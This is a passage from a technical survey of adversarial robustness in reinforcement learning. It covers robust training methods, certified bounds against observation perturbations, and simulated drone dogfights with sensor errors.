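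Li and colleagues also trained DQN agents to reduce either the average Bellman error or the average squared Bellman error. Both kinds scored zero under attack on RoadRunner, while CAR-DQN scored about 48,000. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training must control the largest error. But CAR-DQN differs from the other agents both in searching for the worst observation near each recorded state and in giving larger errors more weight.

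A version of CAR-DQN that kept the search but weighted all steps equally still scored 36,740 under attack on RoadRunner and 1,316 on BankHeist, so most of the robustness came from the search. Training on only the largest error in each batch reduced the RoadRunner score to 24,540, probably because the network then learned from too few examples. The results support controlling the largest error near each visited state more than they support concentrating on the worst state overall.

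For games with a few discrete actions and changes too small to see, the evidence suggests that robustness need not reduce natural reward. CAR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both stayed within about 3 per cent of DQN's natural reward or exceeded it. SA-DQN's lower score on Freeway was therefore a weakness of that method and not an unavoidable effect of robustness. CAR-DQN's higher natural reward on RoadRunner may be partly due to longer training, since it started from a finished DQN agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps. Like the 2020 tests of SA-DQN, these tests include no attack designed to lower reward.

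### Robots with continuous actions

The theorem about Q* assumes a finite number of actions. A robot's best torque usually changes slightly with its state, so neighbouring states rarely share exactly the same best action, and the consistency assumption fails almost everywhere. A slightly wrong torque may reduce the reward very little, so a robust policy could still perform nearly as well as the optimal one when its observations are accurate, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

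*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, whose first author also led the work on CAR-DQN, accepts that optimality and robustness agree in principle and measures the gap between them in practice. It compares PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which trains an agent to maximise its reward under the strongest adversary that training can find. The table shows natural reward and the lowest reward under six attacks, including learned adversaries and PA-AD, for the median of 17 agents per method.

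| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |
| CAR-PPO | 3711 / 1652 | 4755 / 4303 | 5053 / 4860 | 5029 / 3099 |

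ARPO's agents were far more robust than PPO's, but their natural rewards were 32 to 72 per cent lower. On Ant, the strongest attack reduced ARPO's reward by less than 4 per cent, but that reward was already low without an attack.

The paper attributes this gap to the way the agents learn. PPO and ARPO both improve a policy in small steps and can stop wherever no small change helps, even if a much better policy exists. A strong adversary lowers the training objective sharply for fragile policies and hardly at all for robust ones. If the route from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, every small step along it lowers the objective, and training gets stuck. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy of this kind. The agent that does not cross the bridge is stuck in a similar way.

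The remedy, bilevel ARPO (BARPO), replaces the strongest adversary with one that looks for the largest change in the agent's action distribution, as the MAD attack does. This adversary is often less harmful, so training has more ways to reach better policies. Unlike SA-PPO, BARPO trains the agent to earn reward while acting on the adversary's false observations.

BARPO's natural reward was 75 to 156 per cent higher than ARPO's, and its worst-case reward was higher by 4 per cent on Hopper and up to 209 per cent on HalfCheetah. BAR-PPO, the version in the table, also includes PPO's ordinary objective. This raised natural reward further, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant, but reduced worst-case reward on Walker2d from about 3,470 to 2,699. Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO also restored natural reward, which reached 4,997 on HalfCheetah, but worst-case reward there stayed near 1,100.

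BARPO did better than ARPO with and without attacks, so robustness did not require losing most of the natural reward that ARPO lost. The paper's comparison leaves out CAR-PPO, which Li and colleagues introduced ten months earlier. CAR-PPO adds a second term to PPO's loss, which is the same loss computed for the worst allowed observation, and gives the largest losses the most weight. Both papers report almost identical figures for PPO and SA-PPO, so their results are comparable. CAR-PPO had a higher worst-case reward than BARPO on all four robots.

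CAR-PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. On Walker2d, its worst-case reward was 4,303 with λ = 100, but 1,098 with λ = 10 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. The two lower rewards are not far from SA-PPO's 997. Someone training a new robot would need to run the strong attacks during tuning to find a good value of λ.

These results show that robots can gain a great deal of robustness with little or no loss of natural reward compared with PPO. Even SA-PPO stayed within about 5 per cent of PPO on HalfCheetah here, so the halving of its reward in 2021 was not inevitable. But matching PPO in these tests does not prove that robustness requires no loss of reward, because PPO can do better. Its median agent on HalfCheetah earned 5,048 here, compared with 7,117 in 2021. On Hopper, CAR-PPO still lost more than half of its reward under attack. The experiments do not show how much of that loss better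 training could remove and how much comes from observations that leave the right action unclear.

### Adversaries that leave part of the reward within reach

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) limit how much harm the adversary may do during training, and do not assume that the best ordinary policy is robust. If a robot must cross a narrow bridge and the adversary completely hides the robot's position, no policy can succeed and the robot learns nothing useful. The same attack may be harmless on open ground, so a single limit on attack strength is too high in some places and too low in others.

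An attack is α-reward-preserving if, after any action in any state, an agent that has adapted to the attack can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Q_normal is the best value achievable without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable under the most harmful attack. If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α = 0.6, a value of at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68 must remain achievable.

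α also determines when an agent should switch to a safer route. If the attack leaves exactly the required minimum, the agent should switch when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that normally loses 10 points is worthwhile only if it gains more than 15 in the worst case. If every action would be worth the same under the most harmful attack, the action that is best in normal conditions stays best, and the agent learns to recover from errors without changing its route.

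Exact values are unavailable for a large task, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to estimate the agent's future reward for each attack strength. At each step, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that keeps the estimate above the required minimum. It then draws the actual strength at random, with 99 per cent of draws below this limit. The occasional stronger attacks keep the critic's estimates accurate over the whole range. A gradient determines the direction of the false observation. The method only approximates the definition, because the critic estimates the reward of a slightly older copy of the agent instead of an optimal one.

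Schott and colleagues took a SAC agent that had already learned HalfCheetah and trained it for another 30 million steps under these attacks. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every tested strength and without an attack. With other attack methods, agents trained at a fixed strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

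This is encouraging evidence that an adversary can adapt to the situation without lowering natural reward, but it comes from one robot and three training runs per setting. The tests used only gradient-based and random attacks, so the finished agents never faced a learned adversary.

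## Guaranteed limits on what an attack can do

An attack gives only an upper limit on an agent's worst-case reward, whereas a certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation can change an action, or lower the return, beyond a stated amount. In the 2020 Atari tests, Zhang and colleagues trained two SA-DQN agents that both won every point on Pong under attack. They could prove that no perturbation within the budget would have changed any action of the agent trained with convex relaxation, but they could not prove this for any action of the agent trained with a gradient search.

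### Certificates for single actions

To change a DQN agent's choice, the adversary has to lift another action above a*, the action with the highest Q-value. For each alternative a, convex relaxation gives a number u(a) that satisfies

$$Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*) \le u(a) \quad \text{for every } \hat s \in B(s)$$

If u(a) is negative for every alternative, the agent keeps a* whatever the adversary shows it. Bounding the difference between two values works better than bounding each value separately. Suppose a network rates "up" at 2.0 and "down" at 1.5, and a perturbation can move either value by 0.3. Separate bounds allow "up" to fall to 1.7 while "down" rises to 1.8, so they cannot certify that the agent will keep choosing "up". But if both values depend on the same pixels and mostly rise and fall together, "up" may always stay at least 0.4 ahead, which a bound on the difference can prove.

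At a budget of 1/255, the SA-DQN agents trained with convex relaxation had certificates for 100 per cent of their actions on Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent on BankHeist and 47.5 per cent on RoadRunner. The agents trained with a gradient search had no certified actions in any of the four games. This is probably because training with convex relaxation lowers the same kind of bound that the certificate later uses.

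An attack can fail even when an action has no certificate, because the bound may be too loose. More than half of the RoadRunner agent's actions had no certificate, yet the attack did not lower its score. A certified action can also be a poor one. No perturbation within the budget could change the Freeway agent's actions, but the agent scored lower than ordinary DQN.

Continuous actions nearly always shift a little, so Zhang and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on how far the action can move. The table gives the average limit for DDPG and for SA-DDPG with convex relaxation. Each action value lies between −1 and 1.

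| Task | DDPG: limit on shift | SA-DDPG: limit on shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.97 | 0.18 |
| Hopper | 2.61 | 0.05 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Reacher | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 2.48 | 0.17 |

The penalty lowered the limit on every task, but a low limit did not mean a small loss of reward under attack. Hopper had the lowest limit and lost over 60 per cent of its reward, while the pendulum had the highest and lost none. The amount of reward lost to a shift of a given size depends on the robot.

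On Walker2d, the average upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.098 for SA-PPO and 31.6 for PPO. A divergence of 0.098 still allows a total variation distance of about 0.18, but at γ = 0.99, Theorem 5 gives a useful limit on the loss only when that distance is 0.01 or less.

### Why certified actions do not add up to a certified return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacked agent acts exactly as it would have without the attack. Given the same start and random events, it passes through the same states and earns the same return. Zhang and colleagues could therefore guarantee the scores of their Pong test episodes.

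The guarantee breaks down once some steps lack a certificate. If an episode has n such steps and the adversary can cause any of m actions at each, someone has to check

$$m^n$$

trajectories to find the lowest return. (The 2020 paper prints nᵐ.) With 20 steps and 3 actions this is about 3.5 billion, whereas the printed formula would give only 8,000. The real number can be higher, because a changed action leads to new states, where further actions may lack certificates.

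A small difference in the certified share can determine whether the check is possible. At BankHeist's 98.4 per cent, 1,000 steps include about 16 without a certificate. With two possible actions at each of those, there are 65,536 trajectories, which a fast simulator could run. At RoadRunner's 47.5 per cent, 100 steps include about 52 without a certificate, which gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ trajectories. A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many possible trajectories, so they cannot all be checked. A proof would need limits on the reward and the next state for a whole range of actions, and the physics of most robots is too complicated to derive them.

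### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Instead of proving that the action stays the same, an agent can use the bounds to choose a safer one. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave a trained DQN network unchanged and alter only how the agent picks its action. If the observation is within ε of the true state, the true state is also within ε of the observation. Their method, CARRL, applies the rule that Sun and Zheng later combined with memory, and takes the action whose lowest Q-value over these possible states is highest:

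$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} Q(s, a)$$

Suppose a car's network gives driving on a value of 10 at the reported position, but −50 at another position within the possible error, where there is a wall. Swerving has a value of 8 at the reported position and at least 7 at any position within that error. DQN would drive on, and CARRL would swerve.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for a moving robot. CARRL therefore replaces the network with a linear function that never exceeds the Q-value anywhere in the set. If this function has slope Aᵢ for reading i and a constant c, its lowest value is

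$$c + \sum_i A_i \hat s_i - \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, |A_i|$$

Each reading has its own limit εᵢ, so a designer can allow for an error in position while treating speed as exact. For a small network with 11 possible actions, a decision took about 20 milliseconds.

In a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, CARRL reduced collisions under both noise and attacks, and lost little reward when the observations were correct. But when the assumed error exceeded roughly 0.1, the robot moved away from a pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the larger set of possible states included some unlike any in the training data, for which the Q-values were wrong. Even with perfect Q-values, a robot could freeze if every action might lead to a collision.

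*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from 2020, adds a certificate for the chosen action. Let Q_u and Q_l be the computed upper and lower limits on an action's value over all the possible true states. The follow-up proves that the chosen action is worse than the best action for the true state by at most

$$\max_{a} Q_u(\hat s, a) - Q_l(\hat s, a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

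If driving on is worth at most 12 and swerving at least 7, the car loses at most 5 points by swerving. This bound holds only if the Q-values are right and the actual observation error stays within the assumed limit. The Q-values also measure returns when all later observations are correct, so the bound applies to a single decision, not to an episode of repeated attacks.

The tests often went beyond these conditions. In a pole-balancing task, random errors of up to 0.25 in every reading cut DQN's reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. CARRL had assumed errors of at most 0.05, so its guarantee did not apply. Normally distributed sensor errors raise a similar problem because they have no upper limit. The follow-up suggests assuming a limit of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of readings, but the chance that 20 independent readings all stay within that limit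 is only about 36 per cent.

### Learning a worst-case value during training

CARRL looks for the worst case one decision at a time. WocaR-RL, the method of *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), trains an additional critic to estimate how much reward the agent would earn if an attacker chose the worst possible action at every step. For DQN, one update of this critic runs as follows:

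1. Interval bound propagation gives a range for each action's Q-value in the next state.
2. The program lists the actions that an attacker might cause, which are those whose upper limit is above the lower limit of every other action.
3. From this list it picks the action that the worst-case critic rates lowest.
4. It trains the critic towards the reward plus γ times that action's worst-case value.

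Suppose the ranges for three actions are 1.4 to 2.6, 1.3 to 2.5 and −0.1 to 1.1. An attacker might make the agent take either of the first two actions, but not the third, because its range lies entirely below the others. If the critic's values for the first two are 1.5 and 0.3 and the current reward is 1, the target uses the lower value and is 1 + 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3.

RADIAL-RL's greedy worst-case reward uses a similar list of possible actions but ranks them by the agent's ordinary Q-values. WocaR-RL's critic also accounts for later attacks, without requiring a trained attacker. To concentrate training on important decisions, WocaR-RL gives more weight to the robustness penalty in states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value.

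If its values were exact, the critic would give a true lower limit on the return, because the computed ranges include every action an attack can cause. But a trained network only approximates those values and may overestimate some of them, so WocaR-RL's critic is useful for guiding training but does not certify the agent's return.

### Searching every trajectory an attack could cause

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) was the first to certify the total reward of a trained agent. It first smooths the agent's Q-values by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and averaging the resulting Q-values. A small perturbation changes this average only slightly, because the noisy observations around the true state largely overlap with those around the perturbed one.

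Smoothing gives each state a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the action cannot change. Let q₁ and q₂ be the smoothed values of the two best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For values of 0.6 and 0.5, the radius is about 0.13σ. More noise makes the average smoother, but it also brings the two values closer together, so the best σ depends on the game. Values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited Pong, while robust agents on Freeway could tolerate a σ of 1.

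These radii measure the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, not the change in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 screen by 1/255 gives a length of about 0.33. A radius of 0.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.004 covers only a change of about one brightness step in a single pixel. CROP's certificates are therefore not directly comparable with SA-DQN's.

The same formula gives the perturbation size at which the third-best action becomes possible, then the fourth, and so on. CROP uses these sizes to search for the lowest return:

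1. With no perturbation there is one trajectory, and its return is the first lower limit.
2. The program raises the budget to the smallest size at which a new action becomes possible somewhere along the way.
3. It follows the new action to the end of the episode, together with every other branch that the budget allows.
4. The lowest return found is the lower limit for this budget. The program then repeats the process from step 2.

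The search requires a deterministic environment, a fixed starting state and a limited number of steps. It skips unnecessary branches and stores results for reuse, but the number of trajectories can still grow very large.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods. Freeway agents had much stronger certificates than Pong agents, for which the search gave non-zero limits only at small budgets. RADIAL-DQN had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the strongest on Pong. On Pong, the certified radius rose and fell regularly as the ball moved, which fits the earlier finding that well-timed attacks do the most harm.

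Over a wide range of budgets, the certified return equalled the return under a gradient attack. In those cases, no other attack from the same start could have done more damage. Some agents with the same return under attack had very different certified returns.

### Adding noise to the whole episode

Wu and colleagues also derived limits that need no search and no deterministic environment. The agent acts on observations with random noise added at every step, and the proof treats all the observations of an episode as one long input. If the adversary may add a perturbation of length ε at each of H steps, the whole perturbation has length at most ε√H. One result limits the average return under attack:

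$$\text{average without attack} \;-\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max} - J_{\min})$$

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 100 steps, ε√H/σ is 1, so the formula subtracts about 80 per cent of the full range. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so an agent that always wins by 21 would have a guaranteed average of only about −12.5.

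A limit on the median return is tighter. It guarantees that the median under attack is no lower than the return at percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

without an attack. In the same example this is the 16th percentile. If the noisy agent wins by at least 15 points in 84 per cent of ordinary games, its median result under attack is also at least 15. In the tests, too, this limit was much closer to the rewards under attack than the limit on the average.

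Both formulas treat the perturbations as a list fixed in advance, but a real adversary can watch the game and adapt. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how Kumar, Levine and Feizi addressed this in 2021 with policy smoothing, which gives the adversary one budget to divide among the steps of the episode. They proved that an adaptive adversary can do no better than one that uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. This puts a lower limit on the expected return under any attack, and the limit depends only on the budget, the noise added to the observations and the agent's returns without an attack. The agent has to run with this noise, which may lower its reward even when there is no attack.

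### Limits for returns that vary

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a risk-averse measure of the return X:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

For small β, the measure is close to the expected return plus β/2 times the variance, so it is lower when returns vary more. With β = −1, a guaranteed return of 1 has a value of 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 has a value of about 0.57. The measure never exceeds the expected return, so a lower limit on the measure is also a lower limit on the expected return.

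The proof covers every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked distribution. This set includes all the distributions that the attack can produce and some that it cannot, so the lowest value across the set is a safe lower limit on the value under attack. Calculating this limit reduces to an optimisation over two numbers. The calculation uses simulated episodes without an attack and allows for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence.

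The threat is narrower than in an SA-MDP. One budget covers the whole episode, and the derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. In Lunar Lander, one of the tasks, each observation has eight readings, and an error of 0.025 in every reading over 200 steps has a total length of 1, the largest budget tested. An SA-MDP with the usual limit per reading allows errors of this size at every step, so a certificate based on a total budget would have to cover all of them together.

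Risk-averse training generally raised the certified limits, especially at larger budgets, but too much aversion lowered them. In Lunar Lander, the limits improved as the training value of β fell from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8. One possible explanation comes from a machine-maintenance task in which a repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision, but a very cautious agent wastes money on needless repairs.

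Li, Panda and Xiang do not compare their limits with returns under attack, so nobody knows how tight the limits are. Their formula suggests that some are very loose. When the budget ε limits the sum of the absolute errors, the set allows a total variation distance of up to 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 from the unattacked episodes. With the noise of σ = 0.05 used for Lunar Lander, that distance is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2. The limit at 0.2 therefore has to hold even for an attack that ruins almost every episode, and they test budgets up to 1.

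### Errors and starts outside the proof

Each certificate applies only to one perturbation set. It doesn't cover larger errors or the small screen shifts and rotations that Korkmaz tested. Certificates from a simulator also depend on the simulator correctly modeling what each action does.

The guarantee for Pong covers only the starts that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the game starts at random and they could not check every possible start. If all 50 test episodes had full certificates, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 94 per cent of random starts would have them too. That may be enough for a game, but a vehicle that makes thousands of journeys could still meet many starts without full certificates.

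## Simulated aerial combat with sensor errors

In a dogfight, two aircraft manoeuvre at close range and each tries to get behind the other. A program that learns to dogfight needs the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, which sensors measure with some error. Kong, Zhou and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an modelled a simulated dogfight between two unmanned aircraft as an SA-MDP and trained one of them with SA-DDPG. They published the study, *UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error*, in July 2020, a few months after the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper.

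The SA-MDP's adversary changes only what the agent observes, and in this study it stands for sensor error. It is separate from the enemy aircraft, here called the opponent, which changes the true state by flying.

### The flight model and the observations

The simulator treats each aircraft as a point that has a direction and a roll angle. Its motion follows three equations:

$$\dot v = g\,(n_x - \sin\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{g}{v}\,(n_z\cos\phi - \cos\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{g\,n_z\sin\phi}{v\cos\theta}$$

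Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and θ, φ and ψ are the pitch, roll and yaw angles. (θ is an angle, not the weights of a network.) The load factors n_x and n_z are the forces along and perpendicular to the flight path, as multiples of the aircraft's weight.

The agent commands continuous values of n_x, n_z and φ, and each command takes effect gradually. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 150 metres per second, rolls to 78.5 degrees and pulls a load of 5. The upward part of the load, 5 × cos 78.5°, is about 1 and balances gravity. The horizontal part turns the aircraft by about 18 degrees per second, so a full circle takes about 20 seconds. The model ignores the torques that rotate a real aircraft, so the agent can concentrate on tactics without having to keep its aircraft stable.

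The observation has 14 numbers, seven for each aircraft: three coordinates, the speed and three angles. Kong and colleagues rescale them to comparable ranges, and the perturbation set allows each rescaled number to be wrong by up to ε. These errors represent faults in the agent's readings of its own and its opponent's position, height, speed and attitude.

Their definition allows each reading its own limit, based on its standard deviation, but their experiments use one value of ε for all 14 readings. This models real sensors crudely, because an aircraft usually measures its own speed and attitude much more accurately than its opponent's.

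Errors in position matter most at close range. If the sensors place the opponent 100 metres too far to one side, its apparent direction is wrong by about 11 degrees when it is 500 metres ahead, but by only about 6 degrees when it is 1,000 metres ahead.

### How an aircraft wins

Two angles determine the reward. The antenna train angle lies between the agent's direction of flight and the line from the agent to its opponent, so it is small when the agent points at the opponent. The aspect angle lies between that line and the opponent's direction of flight, and it is small when the agent is behind the opponent.

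The agent receives a reward of +1 in each decision period when the antenna train angle is below 30 degrees and the aspect angle is below 60 degrees. It receives −1 when the opponent has the same advantage, and 0 otherwise. An aircraft wins by holding this advantage for five decision periods in a row.

Suppose the agent flies due north and its opponent is 10 degrees to the right of its nose, heading 40 degrees east of north. The antenna train angle is 10 degrees and the aspect angle is 30 degrees, so the agent earns a point. If the opponent turns to 80 degrees east of north, the aspect angle rises to 70 degrees and the agent earns nothing, even though the antenna train angle is still 10 degrees.

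In this study, an aircraft wins by reaching a good position and holding it briefly. The simulation has no guns, and the winning condition sets no limit on distance, so an aircraft could win from too far away for real gunfire to hit.

### A shaping reward learned from recorded flights

This reward alone gives an untrained agent almost no guidance. Most manoeuvres earn nothing, and Kong and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a point earned 50 decisions later counts for only about 0.5% of a point earned now. They therefore added a shaping reward, an extra signal at every step that indicates whether the agent's situation is improving.

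The shaping reward is a weighted sum of four quantities: the distance between the aircraft, the sizes of the two angles, and the difference in speed. To find the weights, they collected 500 combat trajectories manually on their simulator and applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The method assumes that a trajectory ξ is more probable the more reward it collects:

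$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\xi} w^{\top}\Phi(s)\Big)$$

Φ(s) holds the four quantities in state s, and w holds their weights. If one quantity has a weight of −0.5 and adds up to 4 along one trajectory and 6 along another, the first trajectory is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the second, other things being equal. The program adjusts the weights until the quantities the model predicts match those in the recorded flights. To make this calculation possible, Kong and colleagues divided each quantity into 20 steps and each command into five.

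All four weights were negative, so the agent does better by getting closer, reducing both angles and matching its opponent's speed. The angles had far more influence than distance or speed.

A shaping reward can also distort the task. This one is negative at nearly every step, and a fight ends when either side wins, so an agent could in principle reduce its total penalty by losing quickly. Judging by their win rates, the agents do not seem to have learned to do this, but the reward could still have distorted their behavior in smaller ways.

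### The penalty on the actor

For the robustness penalty, Kong and colleagues use interval bound propagation to compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each of the three commands within the perturbation set. The penalty is the average width of this range over a batch of N states:

$$L_{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u(s_i) - l(s_i)\rVert_2$$

Zhang and colleagues' SA-DDPG penalises the largest shift in the action instead. The width is never smaller than that shift, so reducing the width limits the shift, but the width can be much larger. For the tiny actor with two sensor readings, the computed width is 0.8, while the largest real shift is 0.2.

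As in ordinary SA-DDPG, sensor errors enter training only through the penalty, here with ε set to 0.1.

### What happened in training

Kong and colleagues compared five versions of the algorithm: DDPG alone, DDPG with the shaping reward, and SA-DDPG with the shaping reward and a penalty weight κ of 0.1, 1 or 10. The trained aircraft had more thrust than its opponent and could turn faster, which was meant to keep the two from chasing each other in circles indefinitely.

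DDPG alone did not converge, but the other four versions did. Adding the shaping reward therefore made DDPG converge. No version used the penalty without the shaping reward, so it is unknown whether SA-DDPG could have learned without that reward.

The penalised agents ended with higher average rewards than the unpenalised one. A larger κ slowed learning slightly but improved the final result. Shen and colleagues had likewise found that smoother policies can learn better even without an attack. The evidence from the dogfight is weaker, because Kong and colleagues describe one training curve per version, and chance differences between training runs can be large.

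### Results against a look-ahead opponent

The opponent in most tests plans ahead with a minimax search. At each decision it considers seven standard manoeuvres for each aircraft, such as a hard left turn or maximum acceleration, which gives 49 combinations. It scores the resulting positions by angle, distance and speed, and assumes that the agent will make the choice that is worst for the opponent. In the main test it looked four steps ahead.

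Kong and colleagues tested the agent with κ = 1, now with equal aircraft and observation errors of up to 0.1. In one example, the opponent started behind the agent and flew straight on. The agent somersaulted, let the opponent pass, and was tracking it steadily after about 50 seconds. In another, the aircraft met head-on and the look-ahead opponent gained the better position after about 20 seconds. The agent turned left and had the advantage after 50 seconds.

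Over 1,000 simulations with random starts, the agent won 63.01 per cent, and reaching the winning position took 60 seconds on average. (Exactly 1,000 simulations cannot give this percentage, which would be 630.1 wins. The figure may be an average over groups of starts, or the number of simulations may be rounded.)

The robustness test compared this agent with the one trained with DDPG and the shaping reward but no penalty. Both flew 1,000 simulations for each of five error ranges from 0 to 0.4.

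| Agent | No errors | As errors grow to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG with shaping | about 80% won | falls to about 40% |
| SA-DDPG with shaping, κ = 1 | about 80% won | stays roughly level |

The penalty did not lower the win rate on true observations, and it kept the agent effective with errors four times as large as those it had trained for. In a further test, the opponent looked one to six steps ahead. Both agents won less often as the opponent looked further ahead, but the penalised agent's win rate fell more slowly.

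These figures are hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent from the main test. If the penalised agent wins about 80 per cent of simulations without errors and its win rate stays level as errors grow, it should also win nearly 80 per cent at an error range of 0.1. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because 1,000 simulations estimate a win rate of this size to within about three percentage points. One possible reason is that the agent kept its superior aircraft in the robustness tests, as in training. Kong and colleagues specify equal aircraft only for the main test and do not discuss the difference.

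### Random errors and the worst case

The SA-MDP definition lets the adversary choose the most harmful errors, but Kong and colleagues drew theirs at random. They therefore tested an aircraft with noisy sensors but did not measure the worst case. The attacks on simulated robots showed how much performance can differ between random and worst-case errors.

The weighted-sum calculation for a single network unit gives a rough estimate of the gap between random and worst-case errors. With 14 inputs and weights of equal size, errors drawn uniformly from the allowed range typically move the sum about 6.5 times less than the worst allowed errors do. Random errors of up to 0.4 would then have about the same effect as worst-case errors of 0.06. By this estimate, even the hardest of these tests was milder than the worst case at the training budget of 0.1. A real adversary could also coordinate its errors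 over many decisions, for example by making a turning opponent appear to fly straight.

Stronger tests would not take much compute. The dogfight agent observes 14 numbers, close to the 11 in Hopper, where learned adversaries attack agents successfully. Such an adversary might control only the seven numbers that describe the opponent, since a jammer or decoy can corrupt radar data more easily than an aircraft's own speed and attitude readings.

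The experiment also lacks a comparison with a DDPG agent trained with random observation errors. The unpenalised agent trained only on true observations, so its collapse shows what happens to an agent unprepared for noise. An agent trained with random errors might have coped with them as well as the penalised one did, so it is unclear whether the penalty is better than adding noise in training.

The tests also covered a narrow range of opponents. Apart from the aircraft that flew straight, every opponent used the same minimax search at different depths, and the agent had trained against that search. A learning or human opponent might exploit weaknesses that the minimax opponents never do.

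The study cites Theorem 5 as the reason for the penalty. Because the study uses a low discount factor, γ = 0.9, the theorem's bound is informative for total variation distances below 0.1, compared with 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

But as with any DDPG actor, the bound is useful only if the agent adds random noise to its commands. To bring the distance below 0.1, that noise would need a standard deviation about four times the largest shift. Kong and colleagues mention that such noise could be added at test time but report no tests with it. The bound also applies to discounted reward, which at γ = 0.9 is a poor guide to who wins a fight that lasts a minute.

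### Stacking successive observations

Combining several readings can also reduce sensor noise. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques*, Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) gave a DQN agent its last few observations together, much as the first Atari agents received four screens. Kong and colleagues, whom they cite for the minimax opponent, had tested observation errors three years earlier, though Tasbas, Sahin and Ure describe the simulators of previous studies as noise-free, in contrast to their own.

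Their dogfight is simpler, with two aircraft that move in two dimensions at 4 to 8 metres per second. Each chooses among nine combinations of speed and direction changes. The agent scores when it is behind its opponent, pointing at it, and between 10 and 100 metres away.

The simulator adds normally distributed noise to the opponent's position and direction, then calculates the distance and relative angles from the noisy values. This keeps the distance and angles consistent with each other, whereas adding separate noise to each could give the agent a combination that no real position would produce. Because the noise follows a fixed distribution, Tasbas and colleagues model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process rather than an SA-MDP.

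The table gives the highest score that each agent reached in training. The noise level refers to the opponent's position.

| Noise level | 1 observation | 2 observations | 4 observations | 8 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 105.1 | 106.9 | 104.6 |
| 3 | 102.8 | 102.1 | 101.6 | 102.8 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
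| 40 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

Stacking observations made no difference at low noise. At level 20, stacking eight observations raised the score by 60 per cent, and at level 40 it more than doubled the score, but the agent still recovered only part of the score it had lost to noise. The paper uses variance and standard deviation interchangeably, so level 40 could mean a typical error of 40 metres in each coordinate or only about 6. The difference is important because the agent has to come within 100 metres to score.

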